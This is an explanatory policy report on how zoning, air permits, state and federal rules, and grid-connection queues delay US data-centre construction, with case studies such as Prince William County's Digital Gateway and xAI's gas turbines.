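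Some ordinances allow data centres only with a special-use permit, also called a special exception or conditional-use permit. The planning commission usually holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected board holds its own hearing and votes. The board can refuse the project or approve it with conditions.

Where a district doesn't permit data centres at all, as on much farmland, the developer has to ask for a rezoning. Rezoning changes the law, so the board has wide discretion, and courts rarely overrule a refusal. If the proposal conflicts with the county's comprehensive plan, its long-term guide to land use, the board may have to amend the plan first, which means another round of hearings and another vote.

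Most local rules cover the same subjects. *Siting and Land Use* (Morton, 2026) lists setbacks, noise from backup generators, substation placement and construction traffic. A noise rule may set a decibel limit at the property line and confine generator tests to weekday daytime hours. Water conditions may cap daily use or require recycled water for cooling.

Setbacks, the minimum distances between buildings and the edge of the site, can limit construction more than they seem to. On a square 100-acre plot, a 500-foot setback on every side leaves only 27 percent of the land for buildings. On a 900-acre plot, like those of Meta and Google in Nebraska, it leaves 71 percent. A strict setback therefore favours very large sites, which neighbours may not want.

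An approval is not secure until the time for lawsuits has passed. In Virginia, opponents have 30 days to challenge a rezoning. They often argue that the board broke a rule of procedure, because courts are reluctant to judge whether a rezoning was wise.

Developers go to court too, especially when a county changes its rules after they have spent money. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a suit by ECO TIP West, which says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina. The county had confirmed in a zoning permit that the project was a by-right use. The company argues that this gave it a vested right to build under the old rules, and that the county's later moratorium can't remove that right.

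Some counties lack the power to refuse data centres. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority. Hill County adopted a moratorium anyway, but its commissioners repealed it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. The developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

### Northern Virginia changes its rules

Northern Virginia has more than 150 hyperscale data centres, mostly in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties, and is the world's largest market for them. For years Loudoun let companies build data centres by right in several districts, with only a check by county staff. Its board of supervisors ended this in March 2025, and a new data centre there now needs a special exception, which the board must vote on.

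In neighbouring Prince William County, the largest proposal of all, the Digital Gateway, needed both a plan amendment and rezonings. According to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), QTS and Compass Datacenters wanted to build up to 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres next to the Manassas National Battlefield Park. An official at the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated it would have needed 3 to 6 GW of power. Even 3 GW is well above the 1.9 GW of computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

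Prince William County, Virginia, accepted the application to change its comprehensive plan in June 2021. The board approved the amendment in November 2022 and the rezonings in December 2023, after a 27-hour meeting. Opponents sued, and in August 2025 a circuit court judge voided the rezonings because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. The Virginia Court of Appeals also held the rezonings void but left the plan amendment in place. QTS appealed to the state's Supreme Court, then dropped the appeal in July 2026 (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*). The approvals took two and a half years, and the litigation took about the same time.

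A county can normally correct a faulty notice by advertising the hearing properly and voting again. By the time of the ruling, however, voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which opposed the project, said that the new board would not have approved it and that public opposition ultimately stopped it.

The new board's other decisions support this view. In July 2026 it unanimously refused a plan amendment for another data-centre site of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September it voted to shrink the zone in which companies could build data centres by right, meaning without special permission. Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* reports that proposals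 outside the zone now generally need a special-use permit. The article describes this as the end of by-right approval countywide, although the reduced zone remains. The change does not affect data centres that already exist, are under construction or have an approved site plan.

The county rejected these projects even though data centres are now a major source of its income. It expects about $550 million in tax revenue from them in its 2027 budget, up from $65 million in 2020. On the night of the September vote, the board also rejected a substation that the utility Dominion Energy wanted to build to serve data centres and other customers. A county can therefore hold back a data centre that doesn't need a board vote by refusing the equipment that would power it.

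### Air permits for generators and turbines

A data centre may need an air permit as well as zoning approval. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction begins on any plant that could emit large amounts of a pollutant. State or local agencies usually issue the permit under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The main concern at data centres is nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. A plant is generally a "major" source if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, but the threshold is 100 tons or less in areas that fail federal smog standards and in some industries. A major source has to install strict pollution controls, and the act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application.

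The permit a site needs depends on how much its equipment could emit rather than how much it usually does. This matters most for backup generators, which normally run only for tests and power cuts. Suppose a site has 100 diesel generators, each emitting 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. If each could run for 500 hours a year, the site could emit 1,000 tons a year and would be a major source. If the developer accepts a legal limit of 40 hours a year for each generator, the figure falls to 80 tons. Many data-centre developers accept such limits to get a simpler permit.

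Companies can't use this method for gas turbines that supply a site's everyday power, because those turbines have to run most of the time. They are the main way to open a data centre without waiting for a grid connection, so the rules on turbines affect how much time a company can save.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines there for six months before seeking permits for any of them. None of the turbines had controls for smog-forming pollution.

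Local officials said an exemption let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that 364 days had passed anyway, according to Fortune (2025). On 2 July 2025, about six months after xAI applied, the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The permit required equipment that uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

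Environmental and civil rights groups appealed against the permit, but the county's air pollution board upheld it by 6 votes to 1 in December. The Tri-State Defender reports that the removal of the temporary turbines counted in xAI's favour. The company's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud".

By then xAI had repeated the approach a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second site, Colossus 2. Stan (2026) describes the resulting case in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that they were exempt because they sat on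 trailers and would each stay for less than a year.

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It submitted a Pentagon declaration that xAI's AI model was important to national security, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The department argued that the EPA had already decided not to require these permits. But in January the EPA had written, in a rule on turbine emissions, that a turbine on a trailer could still be "considered stationary".

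The court refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October. Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what the penalty would be.

The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, fines for a year's operation could reach $1.2 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay about that much each month to rent Colossus 1, so even the largest fine might not deter a company from starting early. An order to switch off the turbines would cost far more, and the NAACP is asking for one, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

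Mississippi has granted xAI a permit for 41 more turbines at Southaven. These could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, according to the application cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. That is about 32 tons per turbine for all such pollutants, compared with 63 tons of nitrogen oxides alone for each of the 27 earlier turbines. The turbines may differ in size, however. The NAACP has also appealed against this permit. It argues that the state should have required xAI to pay for emission cuts elsewhere because the Memphis area fails federal smog standards.

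xAI ran its turbines without a permit at both sites, with the consent of local or state regulators, so the case provides little evidence of how long permits delay companies whose regulators insist on them. If Brown's reading of the law prevails, developers will have to wait for a permit before they can use similar turbines.

The EPA has eased the rules in other ways. Its January 2026 rule requires catalytic controls only for large turbines that run heavily. EPA (2026) also created a category for turbines in temporary use and exempted some sources from long-term operating permits. In May the agency had not yet published a definition of a "mobile source turbine", according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). A broad definition could restore some of the exemption that the court rejected.

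### What states added in 2026

Several states have added their own conditions. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed his state's conditions by executive order on 18 August, after the state Senate declined to act on a bill that the House had passed. Some commentators describe them as a new law, but a later governor can repeal them without a vote because they were imposed by executive order.

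*Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts* (2026), an order from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, covers new permit applications for data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers can sign a binding agreement to meet the state's GRID requirements on energy costs, openness, local jobs and the environment. Developers who don't sign can still apply, but on worse terms.

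| | Developer signs the agreement | Developer does not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State review begins | Before local approval, if the developer wishes | Only after local approval and any water permits |
| State permits issued | One by one, after local approval | All together, after every review is complete |
| State's guaranteed processing times | Apply once local approval is in place | Do not apply |

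Crucible Capital roughly estimates that zoning and environmental permits together take 6 to 18 months in an ordinary case if the two processes overlap completely, but 9 to 30 months if the state waits for the local decision.

Under Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's order, a developer can no longer collect state permits during a local dispute and then use them to put pressure on the town. Columbia Gorge News describes the order as giving local communities a veto, but developers already needed local approval to build, and the order doesn't give towns any new grounds for refusal. Pennsylvania's courts also require towns to allow every lawful land use somewhere. Aton and Marshall (2026), in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*, expected the order to halt projects that local officials oppose.

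The order cites reports of more than 100 proposed data centres in Pennsylvania, but the state environmental department had received permit applications for only 20. Robinson, in *Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*, a set of slides from the governor's office, counts five with permits for a first phase. State permits can't have been delaying projects that had never applied for one, though some of these may have been waiting for local approval. According to the slides, the order does not cover related infrastructure outside the data centre.

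Thompson and Richesin (2026) report that South Dakota's S.B. 135, passed in March, bars the state from overriding local limits on data centres. The law also requires a study of each project's water use, after which a state board sets a limit. New York's governor went further with a one-year moratorium on discretionary environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts.

### When federal environmental review applies

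The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. A private data centre on private land, with county zoning and state permits, usually involves no such decision, so it needs no federal review. Review may apply if the developer leases federal land, receives substantial federal funding, or needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands. An air permit doesn't trigger review, because Congress has exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act.

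Where environmental review applies, its length depends on the expected harm. Agencies can exempt categories of minor projects. For other projects, they write a short environmental assessment or, if the effects are likely to be significant, a full environmental impact statement. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for a full statement, though agencies can extend them.

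Agencies don't have to choose the least harmful option, but opponents can sue if an agency's environmental study is inadequate. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such suits harder to win by telling judges to defer to agencies on how much to study.

Some states have similar laws that cover state and local decisions. A project in New York or California that avoids federal review may still need a long state review.

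### Federal attempts to speed up building

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to related power lines and other equipment. The order offers these projects loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), adds that agencies are to speed up environmental reviews.

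Federal money could trigger a review, so the order presumes that support worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to require one. It also tells the EPA to simplify its rules and the Army Corps to consider a standard wetlands permit for data centres. In September 2025 the EPA said it planned to let developers build the non-emitting parts of a site before they get an air permit. This could save months on a site with its own turbines, because construction could overlap with the permit review.

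The order also tells agencies to offer federal land. That month, the Energy Department named sites at the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Federal land gives a developer some protection from county zoning, but leasing it normally requires a federal review that a private site would avoid. Federal land is therefore most attractive where local opposition is strong and the agency can complete its review quickly.

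The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate in November 2026 and the House on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the act would speed up federal approval of energy infrastructure, including high-voltage lines, and that it was before the president on 2 December. *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that it would also allow data centres on public land, reduce tribal nations' input and weaken environmental protections. Senator Maria Cantwell objected that the Senate had held no hearings on it.

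These measures concern decisions that federal agencies make or regulate. A presidential order can't override local zoning, but an act of Congress could. A 1996 law already prevents cities from rejecting a mobile-phone mast over radio emissions that meet federal standards, and requires them to decide on applications within a reasonable time. A similar law for data centres could restrict counties' reasons for refusal or force them to decide faster.

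| Source of delay | Who decides | What a federal order can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning, special-use permits and local hearings | City or county | Almost nothing on private land |
| Lawsuits over local approvals | State courts | Nothing |
| Air permits | Usually a state or local agency | Ask the EPA to ease national rules, within the limits of the Clean Air Act |
| Wetlands permits | Usually the Army Corps | Speed them up or standardise them |
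| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | Shorten it, or exempt some types of project |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Offer sites and set priorities |

The Digital Gateway failed because of Virginia's rules on public notice and a change of county board, so none of these federal powers would have saved it. These powers are more useful to a project whose power line crosses federal land, or one that has local support but needs a wetlands permit. Even in air pollution, where the rules are federal, the Justice Department could not stop the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI.

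## How grid connection limits new data centres

A data centre with zoning approval and all its environmental permits still needs electricity, and the largest sites draw as much as a big city. The local utility has to check that its lines can carry that much power. There must also be enough power plants to supply it on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year. These checks, and the construction that follows, often take longer than zoning approval.

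### From application to switching on

The details vary by region, but a large load usually goes through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What can cause a wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The developer tells the utility where it wants power, how much and when | Incomplete plans, no proof of control over the land |
| Deposit | The developer pays for the study and may have to post security | Arranging the money |
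| Study | Engineers model the grid with the new load added | A backlog of requests, or a new study when an earlier project drops out |
| Upgrade plan | The utility lists the lines, substations and transformers it needs to add | Disagreement over what is necessary |
| Cost allocation | The utility and regulators decide who pays for each item | Disputes with other customers |
| Contract | The two sides agree on megawatts, dates and minimum payments | Negotiation, approval by regulators |
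| Energising | The utility finishes the work, tests the connection and raises the power in stages | Late equipment, too few power plants |

In the study, engineers simulate the loss of one line or power plant at a time to see whether the rest of the grid would keep working. Data centres need extra checks because many of them can disconnect at once. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power within seconds, which left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much supply. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, therefore limits changes in a large load's demand to 20 megawatts a minute, so a 500-megawatt site needs at least 25 minutes to reach full power.

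Deciding who pays is simple for a line that serves only one site, but harder for upgrades further away. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including northern Virginia. When one of its utilities upgrades local lines for a new load, all customers in that utility's zone share the cost. For the biggest regional lines, PJM spreads half of the cost over the whole region in proportion to demand and charges the rest to the zones that use them most.

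FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a commenter, Buckeye, which estimated that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion Energy's zone, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of spending on transmission lines across PJM. That is a one-time cost of $1.2 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt every year, so its owner could afford the lines. The dispute is over how much of the cost other customers should pay.

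### Why a connection is a kind of permit

Many utilities are private companies, but the state usually gives each one the exclusive right to deliver electricity in its area. In return, the utility has to serve customers there on terms that public regulators approve. A developer who is unhappy with the wait can't ask a competitor to connect the same site. The connection agreement is therefore a form of public permission, even when both parties are private companies.

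Federal and state governments split authority over grid connections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, and its 2026 order claims exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads. States control retail electricity sales and decide where data centres and power lines can go. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's control.

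Unlike a county board, a utility normally can't refuse a customer because the neighbours object. But the utility can take years to approve a connection, or it can offer terms that a developer can't finance.

### Paperwork and hardware

Some of the wait for a grid connection has procedural causes, such as a backlog of studies, a dispute over costs or a government halt. Regulators could shorten that part by changing the procedure. The rest lasts until the missing lines, transformers and power plants are built.

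PJM's new power projects can take longer to build than to approve. In June 2026 FERC accepted a fast track for up to ten large power projects a year, and four months later PJM approved 2.1 GW of them (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). The projects are only two storage sites and an expansion of a gas plant, but PJM expects them to be running by mid-2029, so construction could take almost three years.

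Delays from grid studies and equipment orders tend to add up, because a utility doesn't know which transformers to order until the study is complete. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. If a project needs two years of studies and then three years of equipment orders and construction, halving the study time would cut the total wait from five years to four, and abolishing the study would still leave a three-year wait.

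Some of the construction time is also due to rules, because the utility may need approval for its own lines and substations.

### Requests that will never be built

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main Texas grid, had received requests to connect large electricity users totalling about 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) puts the total at 474 GW by August 2026. ERCOT's record demand as of the end of 2025 was 85.5 GW.

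Chip supply alone makes it very unlikely that developers will soon build enough to use all 474 GW requested. Nvidia's GB200 systems would need about 227 million chips to use that much power, which is nearly ten years of the world's AI chip output at the rate JPMorgan expects for 2027. Data centres account for most of the requests, but some come from factories and other customers.

Queues overstate demand mainly because one project can appear in several of them. A developer planning a single 500-megawatt data centre may apply to five utilities because it doesn't know which will be quickest. The queues then show 2,500 megawatts. Applying costs much less than a year's delay, so this makes sense for each developer, but it lengthens the wait for all of them.

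Competition between developers has the same effect. If a hyperscaler looks for 1 GW of data-centre capacity and four developers each request power for a site they hope to lease to it, the queues show 4 GW. Rules that require developers to disclose duplicate requests will not catch this, because all four can truthfully say that they have not applied anywhere else.

Contracts are a better guide to data-centre demand than connection requests. The table gives figures for two utilities in the PJM grid region, from before AEP Ohio changed its rules in 2025.

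| Utility | Requested or under discussion | Under full supply contracts | Built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEP Ohio | 30 GW | 4.4 GW | About 0.6 GW in central Ohio in 2024 |
| Dominion Energy, Virginia | 40 GW at the end of 2024 | 9 GW | About 1 GW connected during 2024 |

Dominion's 40 GW counts only customers who have signed some form of agreement, so it excludes casual enquiries. But about 26 GW of it came from customers who had only authorised engineering work on a substation. Even a site with a contract may use less power than the contract allows, because data centres often start small and take years to fill.

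PJM has no queue for large loads. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), PJM relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. Since 2026, utilities have had to report the status of each contract and ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. PJM expects firm commitments for the near-term years of its forecast and treats later projects as less certain. The forecast affects everyone else too, because PJM uses it to decide how many power plants and lines the region needs.

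### What deposits and minimum payments change

Study deposits are usually too small to deter a serious speculator, though FERC thought SPP's would discourage speculative requests. SPP charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed electrical study. A 500-megawatt data centre costs more than $4 billion a year, so $310,000 is a cheap way to reserve a place in several queues.

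Minimum payments can reduce how much grid capacity data-centre developers request. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data-centre contracts in central Ohio in 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 megawatts. It requires these customers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200 still pays for 425. By September 2025 data-centre requests to AEP Ohio had fallen from 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts.

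The 17 GW of requests that disappeared may have included real projects whose developers lacked the credit for such a long commitment or moved to a state with easier terms. But the requests that remained were much more likely to lead to construction, and the utility had to study fewer data centres that would never be built.

FERC proposed a similar approach elsewhere in its 2026 orders. According to the law firm White & Case, large loads would sign agreements to make a minimum contribution to the cost of the grid, backed by financial security. If a data centre closed early or never opened, other customers would then pay less for the lines built for it.

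### The federal proceeding and PJM's proposal

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, giving each 60 days to defend or change its rules. FERC's announcement lists five subjects: faster studies, fair cost sharing, data centres beside power plants, services for flexible customers, and power plants that serve nearby large loads.

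FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear about how PJM and its utilities study large loads. It described a timely study as one that takes 60 to 90 days. FERC also proposed classifying a new customer as a large load if it needs at least 50 megawatts and connects at high voltage.

Five of the operators submitted plans to FERC in November (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM's is the most ambitious. PJM would study new power plants and large loads together, in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Developers would have to commit money earlier, and states would see which grid costs data centres cause. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

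Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Some large customers oppose PJM's plan. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow down both new power plants and new customers. This is plausible, because in a joint study a data centre that is ready to build may have to wait while engineers redo the calculations after a power plant drops out. But separate studies can lead a utility to build lines it wouldn't need if the plant and the data centre were close together.

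New data centres also need enough power plants to supply them, which faster studies will not provide. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and the price shows how scarce they are. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. For the year starting in June 2027 it reached the legal maximum of $333, and PJM was still about 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. In April 2026 FERC extended the price limits for two more auctions.

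At $333 per megawatt per day, capacity costs about $122,000 per megawatt a year, or 1.4 percent of the full cost of a data centre. That is much too low to deter AI companies, although it raises household bills. Because the price can't rise further, the shortage leads to waits and to rules about who gets power first.

PJM proposed a rule under which it would cut power first to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

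### Texas adds conditions, then stops

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. It requires new electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop the project. Those connected after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Connection requests still more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026. Customers don't have to disclose applications in other states, and the fee is tiny compared with the value of an early connection.

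On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting to connect. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that both had to stop approving connections until the audit was done. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, or they may lose access to the grid. Because water use and community effects have little to do with whether a line can carry more power, the audit made a technical procedure more like a planning decision, in a state whose counties generally have no zoning powers.

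ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects. The order changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By mid-September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and it aimed to finish by December.

The halt also delayed Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study many large requests as a group. That delay could be the halt's most lasting effect, because a project can't start its long wait for a transformer until the study is finished. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, writes that the halt could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. But if the audit removes enough duplicate requests, later studies should be quicker and more accurate.

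### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data centre that agrees to use less power in those hours may be able to connect before anyone builds new lines or power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 paper by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the existing American power system could supply 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand, if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could have used in a year.

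The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions, which together cover about 95 percent of the country's peak. They assumed that each region could safely supply its highest past summer or winter demand at any time in that season. Then they added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total exceeded that peak. The share of electricity that the new load gives up is:

r = Σ max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

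D is the existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load and P is the seasonal peak. The sum covers all 8,760 hours of the year. The researchers increased L in each region until r reached 0.25 percent, then added up the regional values of L. The total rises to 98 GW when r is 0.5 percent and to 126 GW when r is 1 percent.

Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's electricity is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. In the study, the new loads reduce their demand in about 85 hours a year, so the average cut during those hours is about a quarter of their demand. *Feeding the Beast* (2026), an article in the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, cites a similar finding from the International Energy Agency about reducing demand 1 percent of the time, which is 88 hours a year and so close to the study's 85.

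This is a very good bargain for an AI company. At the late-November rent of $9.07 an hour for a B200 chip, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment would earn about $38 billion a year. Losing 0.25 percent of that would cost $95 million, while opening a month earlier would bring in about $3.2 billion. The company could pause training, move work to another region or run on batteries. It could also use its diesel generators if their air permits allow it.

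However, 76 GW is an upper estimate. The Duke study leaves out the limits of power lines, so a region may have spare power plants but no way to get their output to a data centre. It also leaves out spring and autumn maintenance, when a constant new load would still need the plants being serviced. Past peaks are also a poor guide to future supply where old plants are closing. PJM missed its reliability target for 2027, so it can't count on the same reserves.

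In a December 2025 study, the software company Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab modelled the lines around six possible sites in PJM. They found that grid power was available there for more than 99 percent of hours, and that flexible sites could open three to five years earlier than ordinary ones. However, six sites can't show how much flexible load the region could take, and Camus sells software for managing such loads. Each new flexible customer also uses up some of the spare capacity, so earlier ones face more hours of cuts unless their contracts set a limit.

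Grid operators have begun to offer interruptible contracts. SPP's service, which FERC accepted in June 2026, lets a large load connect before the necessary lines and power plants are ready, using whatever power is available. It lasts at most seven years, so that customers don't put off arranging a permanent supply. PJM's November proposal includes a similar interim service. Lenders may still hesitate to finance such sites, since a tenant that expects power around the clock could refuse to pay full rent for a site that has to cut back.

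### Generating power on site

The other way to open early is to build a power plant next to the data centre. Electricity makes up only about 7 percent of a chip's full cost, so companies have good reason to pay even twice the usual price to get power sooner.

The need for reliability makes on-site power more expensive. When a generator on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the difference, but an isolated data centre has only its own spares. Suppose a 500-megawatt site uses 50-megawatt gas turbines that fail independently and each work 95 percent of the time.

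| Turbines installed | Time with full power |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% |
| 12 | 98% |
| 14 | 99.95% |

To get close to the grid's reliability, the site has to buy 40 percent more turbines than it normally needs. It also needs batteries, because thousands of chips working on the same training run can raise and lower their power demand together faster than a turbine can adjust its output.

Data centres that generate their own power can also face long waits. In 2025 some buyers of the largest gas turbines faced waits of up to seven years, longer than the typical wait for a grid connection. Smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells arrive sooner but usually cost more per unit of electricity. A gas plant also needs a pipeline with spare capacity and an air permit. Solar panels and batteries need neither, but they take up a lot of land.

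Some developers instead build beside an existing power plant. Delays in PJM have made this popular, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. It saves time on power lines but adds no electricity to the region, because the power the data centre uses is no longer available to other customers.

Most sites with their own power still want a grid connection, if only as a backup. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three services for data centres beside power plants, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) describes. The first lasts only until the grid upgrades are ready. The second guarantees a fixed amount of grid power, so a 500-megawatt site with a 400-megawatt plant might reserve only 100 megawatts. The third also provides a fixed amount, but PJM can interrupt it.

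PJM's rules used to let customers subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand used to calculate their transmission charges. According to the National Law Review, FERC has accepted a 50-megawatt threshold for this subtraction, and backup generators do not count towards it. A large AI campus with its own generation can therefore no longer rely on the grid for emergencies while paying almost nothing towards it.

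A company can also combine the two approaches. If it can obtain turbines and a permit to run them, it can open the data centre early on its own power and connect to the grid when the lines are ready. It then runs the turbines at peak hours, so that it can draw less power from the grid without stopping the chips.

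## Counts of blocked projects, moratoriums and local votes

Several organisations now count how often local opposition blocks or delays data-centre projects. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reports in *Q1 2026* that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

### What counts as blocked or delayed

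For *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, Data Center Watch searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer proposes something similar at a different site nearby, it counts that as a new project and the old one stays blocked.

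This last rule greatly affects the total. The report lists six blocked projects worth $18 billion, but $14 billion of that came from a single proposal, which the developer Tract withdrew from Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, with the mayor's support. Nearly four-fifths of the "blocked" investment may therefore have only moved to another site in the area.

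The other ten projects, worth $46 billion, were delayed. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County accounted for more than half of that sum and has since failed. Other delays were short. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused GI Partners a permit in March 2024, but the city council granted it five months later. By March 2025, a county board or city council had approved four of the ten delayed projects.

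The researchers do not estimate when each project would have opened without opposition. They warn that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because utilities, infrastructure and market conditions matter too. One of the delayed projects, a $3 billion data centre in Powhatan County, Virginia, won approval by three votes to two after being deferred for about three months. It still needed a new substation and power lines from Dominion Energy, so the deferral may not have delayed its opening.

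### The totals since then

Other organisations count only cancellations. Heatmap Pro, a data service, found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

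| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Announced size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | Up to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
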